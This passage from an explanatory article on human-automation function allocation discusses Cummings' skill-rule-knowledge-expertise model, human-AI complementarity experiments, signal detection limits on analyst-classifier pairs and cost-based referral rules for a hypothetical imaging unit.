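| Knowledge-based | Automation can help organise, filter and synthesise data | Choosing between a river landing and a nearby airport |
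| Expertise | Human reasoning is superior, but automation can help as a teammate | Drawing on experience of many different system failures |

Autopilots are good at keeping an aircraft steady because they sense deviations precisely and correct them almost immediately. People need about half a second to react, and they struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

Responding to warning lights is harder. There are too many procedures to memorise, so the pilot looks up the right one in a manual, and the same alarm sound may indicate any of several faults. Software would carry out the chosen procedure more consistently than a pilot, but it could choose the wrong one if a sensor gave a false reading.

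In 2009, the captain of US Airways flight 1549 judged from the state of the aircraft and its surroundings that he should ditch in the Hudson River. Cummings points out that automation also contributed, because after a complete engine failure an Airbus A320 trims itself and calculates the best gliding speed, which pilots find difficult to maintain. The captain made the knowledge-based decision, and the computer supported it with skill-based work.

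Air France flight 447, which crashed the same year, shows how uncertainty can turn a task suited to automation into one that needs an expert. Cummings considers steady flight the task best suited to automation, but ice on the aircraft's sensors gave the pilots false information, and she argues that they lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope.

### Five questions for a designer

Cummings ends the paper with five questions for engineers. They are easier to use than the table because a designer can answer them without first deciding which kind of behaviour a task involves. The invented imaging unit might answer them as follows:

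1. *Can the sensors supply all the necessary data, reliably enough to match a trained person's skill?* The scanner may produce excellent images, but the classifier falls short if analysts also use referral notes that it can't read.
2. *Is there enough uncertainty in the surroundings or the sensors to require human supervision?* Probably not for routine images from a familiar scanner. A newly installed scanner would be a good reason to supervise more closely.
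3. *Can people make up for weaknesses in the sensors or the software's reasoning without being overloaded?* Analysts might manage to review the 1,900 middle scores each month. Reviewing all 10,000 images would put the unit back where it started.
4. *Can people improve the software's reasoning by guiding it?* An analyst could tell the classifier which earlier image to use for comparison.
5. *Can software reduce the person's uncertainty, or the person reduce the software's?* The software could find similar past cases with known outcomes, and the analyst could order a clearer image.

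The last three questions are about cooperation, which Fitts' list left out by giving each task to one side.

### Applying the model to a fingerprint comparison

Cummings doesn't discuss fingerprints, but comparing them involves steps that seem to fit all four of her categories. Suppose an examiner has to decide whether a partial print from a plastic bottle at a crime scene and a clear print from a suspect came from the same finger.

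| Step | Behaviour | Allocation | Supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing the image so that the ridges stand out | Skill-based | Software does it | The examiner compares the result with the untouched original |
| Checking the print against the laboratory's quality criteria | Rule-based | Software applies the criteria and refers borderline prints | The examiner confirms that the right criteria are in use, and a colleague rechecks a sample of passes and rejections |
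| Explaining an unexpected difference between the prints | Knowledge-based | The examiner decides, and software aligns the prints and measures the differences | The examiner records the explanation and a second examiner reviews it |
| Judging a kind of distortion that nobody has seen before | Expertise | The examiner decides, and software helps to test explanations | A second expert reviews the reasoning, and both can answer "inconclusive" |

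Enhancement suits software because its target, the contrast between the ridges and their background, can be measured. But a sharper image may be less accurate. If the software closes a small gap in a ridge, it removes a detail that the examiner needs, so the original image has to stay available.

The quality check might require a minimum resolution and a minimum number of points where ridges end or split. Software can check both consistently, but it may apply criteria meant for prints on glass to a print on fabric. The laboratory needs to recheck rejections as well as passes, because no later step would reveal that a print was rejected by mistake.

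Suppose a ridge ends in the crime-scene print but continues in the suspect's. The prints may come from different fingers, or the finger may have slid across the bottle and smeared the ridge. The examiner can test the second explanation by working out what else it implies. If the finger slid, the neighbouring ridges should show signs of the same movement, and software can measure whether they do.

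The last step is harder because nobody has a tested model to reason from. Perhaps the bottle lay near a fire and the plastic shrank unevenly. Software could distort a copy of the suspect's print to see whether it would then match the mark. But if the software may distort prints freely, it could make many people's prints fit, so the examiner has to judge how much distortion is plausible. The laboratory could reduce the uncertainty by heating similar bottles with known prints on them.

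Early steps also affect later ones, which the table doesn't show. If the software closes a gap during enhancement, the examiner may later spend an hour explaining a difference that the software created. The person who supervises enhancement therefore has to understand the hardest steps too, even though enhancement is the simplest.

### Whose behaviour does the model classify?

Rasmussen's categories describe how a person performs a task, so the same task can fall into different categories for different people. Rasmussen noted that the boundary between skill- and rule-based performance depends on the person's training and attention. A trainee may use a checklist to decide whether a finger slid, while an experienced examiner sees it immediately. Taken literally, Cummings' table makes the experienced examiner's version the better candidate for automation, even though the prints and the software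 are the same.

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) uses the categories to describe the reasoning that a task needs, "independent of who" performs it. This removes the inconsistency but makes it harder to tell skills from rules. Rasmussen could distinguish them by finding out whether a person was paying conscious attention and could report the rule, but neither test works on a task considered apart from the person doing it.

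Image reading, the imaging unit's main task, fits both the top and the bottom category of the table, and the advice for the two is nearly opposite. Much of what an expert reader does is practised perception, which is close to Rasmussen's skill-based behaviour, so the table would make it the best candidate for automation. But Cummings also describes experts as people who reach quick judgements without comparing all the alternatives. An experienced radiologist fits that description too, and the table lists human reasoning as superior for that kind of work.

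Cummings' definition of skill also leaves out a qualification. Cummings quotes Rasmussen's description of a person responding to an "error signal", the difference between the actual state and the intended one, but Rasmussen's sentence begins with "only occasionally". Rasmussen thought that most skilled movement was too fast for this kind of correction and relied instead on an internal model of the surroundings.

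Cummings' condition for automating skills requires both good sensors and reliable feedback about errors. A classifier can have excellent sensors and still lack the feedback. An autopilot detects an altitude error at once and corrects it, but when a classifier clears a patient who has cancer, nothing in the image signals the mistake.

### How much uncertainty is too much?

Cummings wants uncertainty to be low before a designer automates a skill, but she doesn't say how to measure it or where to set the limit. The imaging unit's figures show why this matters. If someone guessed that every low or middle score was negative and every high score was positive, they would be wrong about 0.05% of the low scores, 5.6% of the middle scores and 10% of the high scores.

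By that measure, the high scores are the most uncertain. Most analysts would probably choose the middle scores instead, because 106 of the unit's 200 positive images are there and a wrong guess would miss them. They would be considering how much harm an error does as well as how often errors happen, but the 2014 model does not include harm.

Cummings anticipates some of these objections. She says that the four behaviours lie on a continuum without clear thresholds, and that her model is a "lens" for thinking about design and isn't meant to replace earlier approaches. She restates the model in *Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018), with the same modest aim of helping people from different technical backgrounds think about function allocation.

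The continuum is a good answer to the complaint that the boundaries are vague, but it doesn't help with image reading, where one task fits both ends. Calling the model a lens is fair for a paper that ends in questions, but Cummings has since used it to support much firmer conclusions, including in 2021 that AI shouldn't operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. A designer can reasonably ask for more precision from a model used to support such a rule.

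Other researchers apply the categories to the person who works with the automation, which avoids the question of whose behaviour the categories describe. *SRK as a framework for the development of training* uses them for operators whose automation switches between levels. Those operators need practised skills and normal procedures, but they also have to reason about whether and when to use the automation. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) uses the categories to sort automation failures into four classes by how the person and the automation interact.

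This use is closer to Rasmussen's own, and it corrects an impression the fingerprint table could give. Enhancing an image may be skill-based work, but deciding whether to trust the enhanced image may require knowledge of how the software works.

### The model applied to machine learning

Cummings' 2021 paper replaces the aviation examples with driving ones. Keeping a car in its lane takes skill, stopping at a stop sign means following a rule, recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves takes knowledge, and making sense of several conflicting signs takes expertise.

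Cummings also explains why machine learning should do worse towards the top of her model. *Bottom-up* reasoning builds a picture of the world from what the senses or sensors detect, while *top-down* reasoning uses expectations to fill in what is missing, as when drivers infer the position of a lane marking partly covered by snow. Cummings argues that machine learning can only reason bottom-up, which makes it *brittle*, meaning that it fails when conditions move outside a narrow set of assumptions.

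Her examples include software that doesn't recognise a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident. In another, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Engineers often respond to such failures by collecting more data, but Cummings doubts this can ever be enough, because each new sensor and each new set of conditions requires more.

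In her slides for *AI Deployment Lessons Learned*, Cummings (2024) writes, "Probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". A classifier that reports a 90% chance of cancer has summarised the cases it was trained on, but it hasn't assessed whether this patient is comparable to them.

In a 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings uses the model as part of her argument for a ban. She accepts that older forms of automation and machine learning have made drones very reliable at skill-based and rule-based tasks. But she argues that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, hasn't reached the levels of knowledge or expertise, and that its fabricated answers add to the uncertainty. This time she also considers harm, plotting systems by how badly a failure could hurt people and by how much their answers vary when the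 input stays the same.

That kind of variation is a poor measure of uncertainty for most classifiers. Cummings writes that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, and Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) quotes her calling them "nondeterministic by design". That fits a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random, but a trained image classifier normally gives the same image the same score each time, even when that score is wrong.

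### How her claims compare with AI in 2026

In 2014 Cummings wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human vision in many respects. She added that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially expertise, was "for now" beyond computers and that progress was slow.

Computer vision no longer lags far behind people at every visual task, and software now helps to read mammograms in Germany's screening programme. But it still has surprising weaknesses. In September 2026 Cummings told Physics Today about a test in which cars drove themselves towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles an hour on a test track. After a couple of hundred runs, her team concluded that one driver-assistance system on the market couldn't reliably detect a pedestrian.

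Her claim about reasoning has held up less well. The 2025 paper still called it "well established" that generative AI, on its own, struggles with mathematical problems. Much of her evidence on reasoning came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That was enough for a gold medal. Both models worked within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

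Solving such a problem looks like knowledge-based behaviour as Rasmussen defined it, because the problem is unfamiliar, no stored procedure solves it, and the solver has to test plans against an explicit goal. If software can do this on five problems out of six, such behaviour is no longer clearly beyond computers.

Cummings could reply as she did to similar cases in 2014, when she played down the achievements of chess computers and IBM's Watson, which had become famous for answering quiz questions, because both worked under low uncertainty. A mathematics problem also involves little uncertainty, since its statement gives all the relevant information accurately.

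The reply is reasonable, but it changes the model. In Cummings' figure, more demanding kinds of thinking come with more uncertainty, so a designer could allocate tasks by either one. But Olympiad mathematics takes very demanding thinking and involves little uncertainty, while detecting a pedestrian may take little conscious thought and involve a great deal of uncertainty. A designer who has to choose between the two axes should now give more weight to uncertainty.

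Watson's later history supports the same conclusion. In 2014 Cummings expected it to help doctors and nurses with diagnosis, but by 2021 was citing it as a costly and potentially dangerous failure in medical uses such as cancer diagnosis. Its success at difficult quiz questions was a poor guide to its performance with incomplete medical evidence. This is only suggestive, because quiz questions and diagnoses differ in more than uncertainty.

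### Uncertainty for whom?

Uncertainty predicts a classifier's failures only if the designer measures it for the classifier rather than for a person. Irons and colleagues define uncertainty as a perceived inability to make accurate predictions, from the point of view of whoever performs the task. They also report the common view that more uncertainty is a reason to keep a person involved. The software misread the stop sign with four stickers, even though a person looking at it would feel no uncertainty.

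The classifier's confidence isn't a safe substitute. In her 2025 paper, Cummings describes a drone that labels a truck as a tank, and says that vision software very commonly gives wrong labels with high confidence. In the invented unit, nine in ten high scores are correct across a normal month, but that figure doesn't show how many of 20 high scores would be correct if they came from a scanner new to the classifier.

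*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) suggests judging uncertainty by how closely a case resembles the training data and how much relevant training data there is. The unit could then flag images from the new scanner even when the classifier was confident about them, and the fingerprint laboratory could flag the print from the melted bottle. But similarity isn't a complete answer either. Cummings cites researchers who made software mislabel an object by changing a single pixel, which leaves the image very similar to the original.

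Recent frameworks also give uncertainty a large role. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (2026), a position paper about manufacturing, divides decisions between people and AI according to risk, uncertainty and the knowledge available to each. Including risk accounts for possible harm, which the 2014 model left out. Knowledge matters because an organisation may keep what it knows in manuals, separate software systems and employees' heads, where an AI system can't access it.

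*The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) adds that the division should change as AI gets better at a task. It describes a range from human work to AI autonomy, with a "zone of uncertainty" in between where allocation is hardest. This uncertainty is about who should do the task, and a designer could face it even when every case was clear. Anyone using Cummings' model should therefore put a date on any list of what computers can't do and plan to review it.

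Improvement may also be uneven. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, describe generative AI as having "jagged intelligence", better than people at some tasks and brittle at others, often for reasons that are hard to see. If they are right, a designer can't assume that software that handles a difficult step will also handle the easier ones below it. The fingerprint laboratory would have to test enhancement separately, even if the same system explained differences between prints well.

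Uncertainty can also affect many cases at once. Cummings told Physics Today that when a power cut hit San Francisco in December, Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for their remote operators. Under her model, a car that can't determine what to do should request help from a person, but too many cars did so at the same time. A faulty scanner could similarly overload the imaging unit by sending thousands of doubtful images to analysts who normally expect 1,900 a month.

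The unit can still use Cummings' model to find the steps that deserve attention, and her five questions to discuss them. Before it allocates the work, it should also split its error counts by the conditions that make a case unusual, such as a new scanner, a blurred image or a patient with rare anatomy.

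## Testing who decides best: analyst, classifier or both

Separate error counts for analysts and a classifier don't show how well the two would do together. An organisation has to test the combination directly, and it can easily misread the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI system's predictions, while the system alone was right 73% of the time. A company that had measured only the first two figures would probably have bought the system to advise its staff, even though the system was more accurate without them.

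The test therefore needs three arms: analysts alone, the classifier alone, and analysts with the classifier, all judging the same cases with known answers. The pair has to beat the better of the other two, a result researchers call *complementarity*. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out the usual formal version, in which the pair's loss, a numerical measure of its errors, must be strictly lower than either separate loss. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property relative to one dataset. This means a pair may achieve it on a supplier's images but not on the imaging unit's.

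Comparing an analyst and classifier working together with analysts alone is still useful where law or policy forbids the classifier from deciding by itself. Even there, the classifier's own result shows how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

### Running the three-arm test

The invented imaging unit could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past images for which a biopsy, later scans or a panel of experts has established the answer.
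2. Fix the classifier's threshold and the method of scoring before anyone sees a result.
3. Run the classifier on all the images.
4. Have each analyst read half of the images alone and half with the classifier's score, then swap the halves after a gap of at least two weeks.
5. Compare the pair with whichever partner did better alone.

Establishing the correct answer for each case is the hardest part. If the unit ordered biopsies only for patients whose images someone had flagged, an image that everybody missed would count as a correct all-clear. In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking five chest specialists to assess every case (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers averaged the specialists' five probabilities for each case and counted it as positive if the average exceeded 0.5. The panel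 can be wrong, but its assessments don't depend on which patients had further tests.

When positives are rare, the test needs a large sample to measure sensitivity precisely. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 20 positives at the unit's prevalence of 2%. If the analysts found 17 of them, their true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 64% and 95%. With 200 positives and 170 found, the range narrows to between 79% and 89%. The unit can add positive images from earlier months and recalculate the results for a prevalence of 2%, but analysts who notice that positives have become common may flag more readily than usual.

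Step 4 includes a gap because analysts may remember an image or the score that came with it. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to check for this. In the first, no radiologist saw the same patient twice. In the second, radiologists read each patient's X-ray under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, they read each X-ray without the AI and then with it. The third design is the easiest to organise, but it can't separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of a second look. The two-week gap seems to have worked, since radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.

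Step 5 can be biased against the pair. If the analysts and the classifier are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and the pair is then compared with that inflated score. In a small test, the unit can use half of the images to identify the better partner and the other half to compare that partner with the pair.

### The best that a pair can do

Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments distinguish two kinds of case, gives an upper limit on how well an analyst and a classifier can perform together. It assumes that each image gives a judge some amount of evidence that the image is positive. Positive images give more evidence on average, but some negative images give more than some positive ones. *Discriminability*, written d′, is the difference between the averages for positive and negative images, divided by the standard deviation within each group.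 A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and one with a d′ of 5 is almost never wrong.

The unit calculates d′ by converting sensitivity and specificity into standard deviations of a bell curve and adding them. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal spread, d′ stays the same when the threshold moves. The analysts' d′ is 3.09, and the classifier's is about 2.95 at either threshold. The two are therefore closely matched, which was hard to see when one had higher sensitivity and the other had higher specificity.

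A simpler example shows what combining an analyst and a classifier can achieve. Suppose the analyst has a d′ of 1.5 and the classifier 2.0. If half the images are positive and neither is biased towards either answer, the analyst is right 77% of the time and the classifier 84%.

The ideal pair weights each reading in proportion to its d′ and adds the two. The gap between positive and negative images is then 1.5 × 1.5 + 2.0 × 2.0 = 6.25. If the readings' errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the spread is only √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 gives a combined d′ of 2.5 and an accuracy of 89%. In general, the combined d′ is the square root of the sum of the squared d′ values.

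### Why shared errors remove the gain

An analyst and a classifier that look at the same image rarely make independent errors. For example, a rib can hide a faint shadow from both. When both then clear the image, their agreement looks like confirmation, even though the rib caused both errors.

If ρ is the correlation between the two judges' evidence among images with the same true answer, the best possible d′ is

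√((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)).

For the analyst at 1.5 and the classifier at 2.0, the gain shrinks quickly:

| Correlation | Best combined d′ | Accuracy | Gain over the classifier alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.50 | 89% | 5 points |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 87% | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 85% | 1 point |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 84% | None |

At a correlation of 0.75, the ideal weight on the analyst's reading is zero. The analyst is still right 77% of the time, but their reading adds no information about the true answer beyond what the classifier's reading provides.

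For the imaging unit, an ideal combination of analyst and classifier would have a d′ of 4.27 if the two judged independently. With the same 196 false alarms that analysts raise now, it would find about 197 of the 200 positive images, compared with their 170. If the two had a correlation of 0.5, it would find about 185. Reaching either figure would require the classifier's underlying score, because grouping scores into three bands loses information. The unit can estimate the correlation from the first two arms of the test, before it uses analysts' time on the third. If the ideal combination at that correlation would barely outperform the better of the two alone, combining them would add little.

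Analysts who overlook the overlap can do worse with the classifier's help than without it. If an analyst has a d′ of 2.0, a classifier has a d′ of 1.0 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the best policy is to ignore the classifier. An analyst who weighs its score as if it were independent evidence falls to a d′ of 1.89, and accuracy drops from 84% to 83%.

Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model what happens as AI systems improve while people keep making it. When the person and the AI share little information, the pair is best at first and the AI alone is best later. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, a better one makes the pair worthwhile, and a still better one should work alone. With high overlap, pairing is never best, and the organisation should switch directly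 from people alone to the AI alone. The model assumes that people never learn to use the AI better. According to the paper, such learning would delay the move to full automation.

The three-arm test provides the data needed to diagnose this problem. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) explains an assisted worker's judgements by how much she recognises the overlap and how much she trusts the AI. Its method requires all three sets of judgements and the true answers.

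### What people do with a good aid

The ceiling assumes perfect weighting, and people fall well short of it even when the evidence is independent. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall in three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 participants recruited at an Australian university. Participants judged whether images of blue and orange dots, mixed 52 to 48, were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each person did 100 trials alone and 100 with an automated aid that was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). The researchers told them how reliable the aid was and, after every trial, whether their answer was correct.

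The aid raised people's hit rate from about 82% to 90% and lowered their false alarm rate from about 14% to between 8% and 10%. They were therefore right about 90% of the time, but they would have been right 93% of the time if they had copied the aid. Across the three experiments, their d′ with the aid was 1.00 below the ideal and 0.29 below that of the better partner alone.

The gap of 1.00 probably overstates what a real service could recover. A computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots on the screen, so the aid's errors were independent of the person's, and the best possible joint performance was high. The gap of 0.29 doesn't depend on this independence and is the one that matters for complementarity.

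In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People could have followed the aid when the number was high and judged for themselves when it was low, but they did no better than in the second experiment, where the aid gave only a colour. Adding a points score in the third experiment made no clear difference either.

Bartlett and McCarley favoured the explanation that people shifted their threshold in the direction of the aid's advice, but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested this explanation at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their threshold too little and sometimes adopt the aid's answer.

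Feedback can bring people closer to a good aid. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products into intact and faulty ones by the length of bars in a picture. Alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.79. Half then worked with an aid that was better than they were, and half with a worse one. Within each half, some learned after every decision whether they had been right.

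| Aid's d′ | Pair with feedback | Pair without feedback | Better partner alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 2.6 (the aid) |
| 1.05 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.79 (the student) |

None of the four pairs did better than its better member alone. Feedback removed most of the shortfall with the good aid but none of it with the poor one. Wiczorek and Meyer think that students with the poor aid should have ignored it. By the signal-detection formula, however, the poor aid could have helped, because sensitivities of 1.79 and 1.05 combine to about 2.1 if the errors are independent. An aid that gives only a yes or no would allow a smaller gain, but the students didn't achieve that either.

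The researchers had expected people to follow an aid whenever they trusted it more than themselves. Students who trusted the aid more did rely on it more, but their confidence in their own work made no measurable difference. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see the arrangement as teamwork and feel they should both accept some advice from a partner and contribute something themselves, whoever is better at the task. If so, the organisation has to tell analysts not only that the classifier is accurate but also who is responsible for which judgement.

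### The average across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be averaged. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

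The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 below the AI. The research that included the hotel reviews also tested people on classifying pictures of birds. Alone, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when advice about it is wrong.

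*Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, turns a similar idea into a condition. It compares how often people keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong with how often they keep their own wrong answer when the AI is right. A person working with the AI beats the AI alone only if the first rate divided by the second exceeds the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. For an analyst who is right 77% of the time and a classifier that is right 84% of the time, that threshold is about 1.55. If the analyst keeps 30% of their wrong answers when the classifier is right, they must keep more than 47% of their right answers when it is wrong. The threshold rises as the classifier improves, so the analyst has to be more selective about when to keep their own answer.

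Their data come from an experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten categories, and the AI got 77 of the images right. In simulations based on the results, using the AI alone improved accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over one person alone, and giving people its advice improved accuracy by 11.7 points. People with AI advice therefore classified images better than either people or the AI alone, so the average loss doesn't occur in every case. But in the subgroup where the AI was clearly superior, using the AI alone improved accuracy by 25.9 points, while giving people its advice improved it by only 21.5. Showing people how certain the AI was made almost no difference, as in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

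The kind of task mattered too. Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss of 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a classifier's users do. When people created something, such as a text, there was a gain of 0.19, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence had no significant effect on the pair's result.

These averages cover only the arrangements researchers chose to test. In more than 95% of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average loss of 0.23 gives the imaging unit a reason to run its own test but is a poor predictor of the result.

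### Radiologists with a chest X-ray classifier

Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the imaging unit's situation. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of each abnormality. Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI system was trained only on X-rays and was never given the history.

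The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's report and the AI's prediction would have reached 0.88. Combining them could therefore have improved only slightly on the AI alone, as the signal-detection account predicts for judges with overlapping evidence. Even among cases with the same true answer, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities where the AI did, which shows that their evidence overlapped.

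On average, the radiologists achieved none of that gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's but no closer to the panel's. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their answers 4% closer to the panel's.

The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Predictions helped when the AI gave an abnormality a low probability, and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that nothing was wrong. A perfect reasoner would never do worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly. In the model that best fits their answers, they give the AI's prediction too little weight and treat it as independent of what they saw in the same X-ray.

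Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given these habits, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, having a radiologist use the AI would be the best choice in many more cases.

### Experiments with newer models

The classifier in that experiment dates from 2019, and Vaccaro and colleagues' first review covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35.

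The earlier pattern therefore holds, and the average loss is if anything larger, although the two confidence intervals overlap. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only suggestive because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

The update has weaknesses too. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. It also excludes simple classifiers, so it is only indirectly relevant to the imaging unit. Fewer than one comparison in ten included the AI alone, so most researchers still leave out the test needed to judge whether pairing an analyst with AI is worthwhile.

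*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. On one dataset of 717 items, people alone were right 46.1% of the time, the language model Gemini 48.8% and the language model Sonnet 53.4%. People with one form of help from Sonnet reached 50.2%, better than people alone but worse than Sonnet. The researchers tried several rules for choosing between a human answer and a model's answer on each item, but none was more accurate than the model it started from. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 66% to 70% of items. Those figures overstate what the pair could achieve, because they include lucky guesses, but they suggest that people and models often failed on different items and that nobody could tell in advance which to trust.

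Pairs can also outperform either partner with current models. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. With help from a language model and a standard ordering formula, they scored 0.534 on average, while the better of person and model, each using the formula without the other, scored 0.484. This gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, ordering stock is different from judging whether an image is positive, and it may leave more room for each partner to improve on the other's plan.

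### Would trained teams do better?

Most of the people in these experiments had only just started using the automated system. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that real operators, unlike the students they tested, are highly trained and know their automation well. A hospital could fairly object that first-time users' results are a poor basis for judging how well its staff would work with a system they know.

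Some evidence supports the objection. Feedback raised the students' d′ with the good aid by nearly half a point. In the 2026 update, online workers recruited for small tasks benefited less from AI than other participants. People also change how they use AI at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs over twelve years. Overall, they agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, so they must have rejected a smaller share later. But a falling rejection rate doesn't show that their diagnoses improved, and the researchers are still trying to estimate whether the AI caused any benefit.

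Professional skill alone doesn't seem to be enough. About 60% of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had used AI tools before. Before starting, all of them studied fifty examples of this system's output and had to answer questions about it correctly. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. A later analysis of the same data found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit. But experience with other tools and fifty examples is much less preparation than a year with one system, so the experiment doesn't show what longer training could do.

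Laboratory conditions can also make analyst-classifier pairs perform better than they would at work. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study saw faulty products half the time and, in the groups with feedback, learned the answer immediately. Analysts in a real service may see few positive images and learn the answers late, if at all, so they have far fewer chances to discover when the classifier is wrong.

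It makes sense to train the unit's own analysts with the classifier, on past images with immediate feedback, and then run the three-arm test on images they haven't seen. The unit can repeat the test after several months of normal use. If analysts and classifier together still do worse than the better of the two alone, the unit could choose between the arrangements for each image. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses part of Agarwal and colleagues' data, covering 159 radiologists, and selects the AI, the radiologist or the assisted radiologist for each case. With no penalty for radiologists' time, this scores about 0.025 higher than the best single arrangement, on a scale from 0 to 1.

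## Deciding which cases the classifier settles alone

The imaging unit needs a rule that assigns each image to the classifier or an analyst before an analyst has seen it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace the standard rule to work Chow published in 1970. In Chow's version, passing a case on carries a fixed penalty. The classifier decides a case itself when the expected penalty for its best decision is lower than that, and passes the case on when it is higher.

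*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. If a referral counts as one-fifth as bad as an error, the classifier clears cases with less than a 20% probability of being positive, flags those with more than 80% and refers the rest. A rough probability is often enough, because the classifier flags a case at either 88% or 96%.

A fixed penalty for referring a case to an analyst can account for the analyst's time, but the analyst's mistakes do more harm in some cases than in others. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) therefore include the analyst's error rates in the referral penalty.

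### The rule in the imaging unit

If p is the probability that an image is positive, the unit's three options have these expected costs:

- *Clear it without review:* p × cost of a miss
- *Flag it without review:* (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- *Refer it to an analyst:* cost of a review + p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

The sensitivity and specificity are the analyst's. The unit refers the image if referral is the cheapest of the three.

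Suppose a review costs 1, a false alarm 5 and a miss 100, and that analysts have their usual 85% sensitivity and 98% specificity on every kind of image. The middle band has 1,900 images, 106 of them positive. Reviewing it costs 3,669 in total: 1,900 for the analysts' time, 1,590 for the positives they would miss and 179 for their false alarms. This table shows the same calculation for every band.

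| Score | Clear all | Flag all | Review all | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 400 | 39,980 | 8,860 | Clear |
| Middle | 10,600 | 8,970 | 3,669 | Review |
| High | 9,000 | 50 | 1,451 | Flag |

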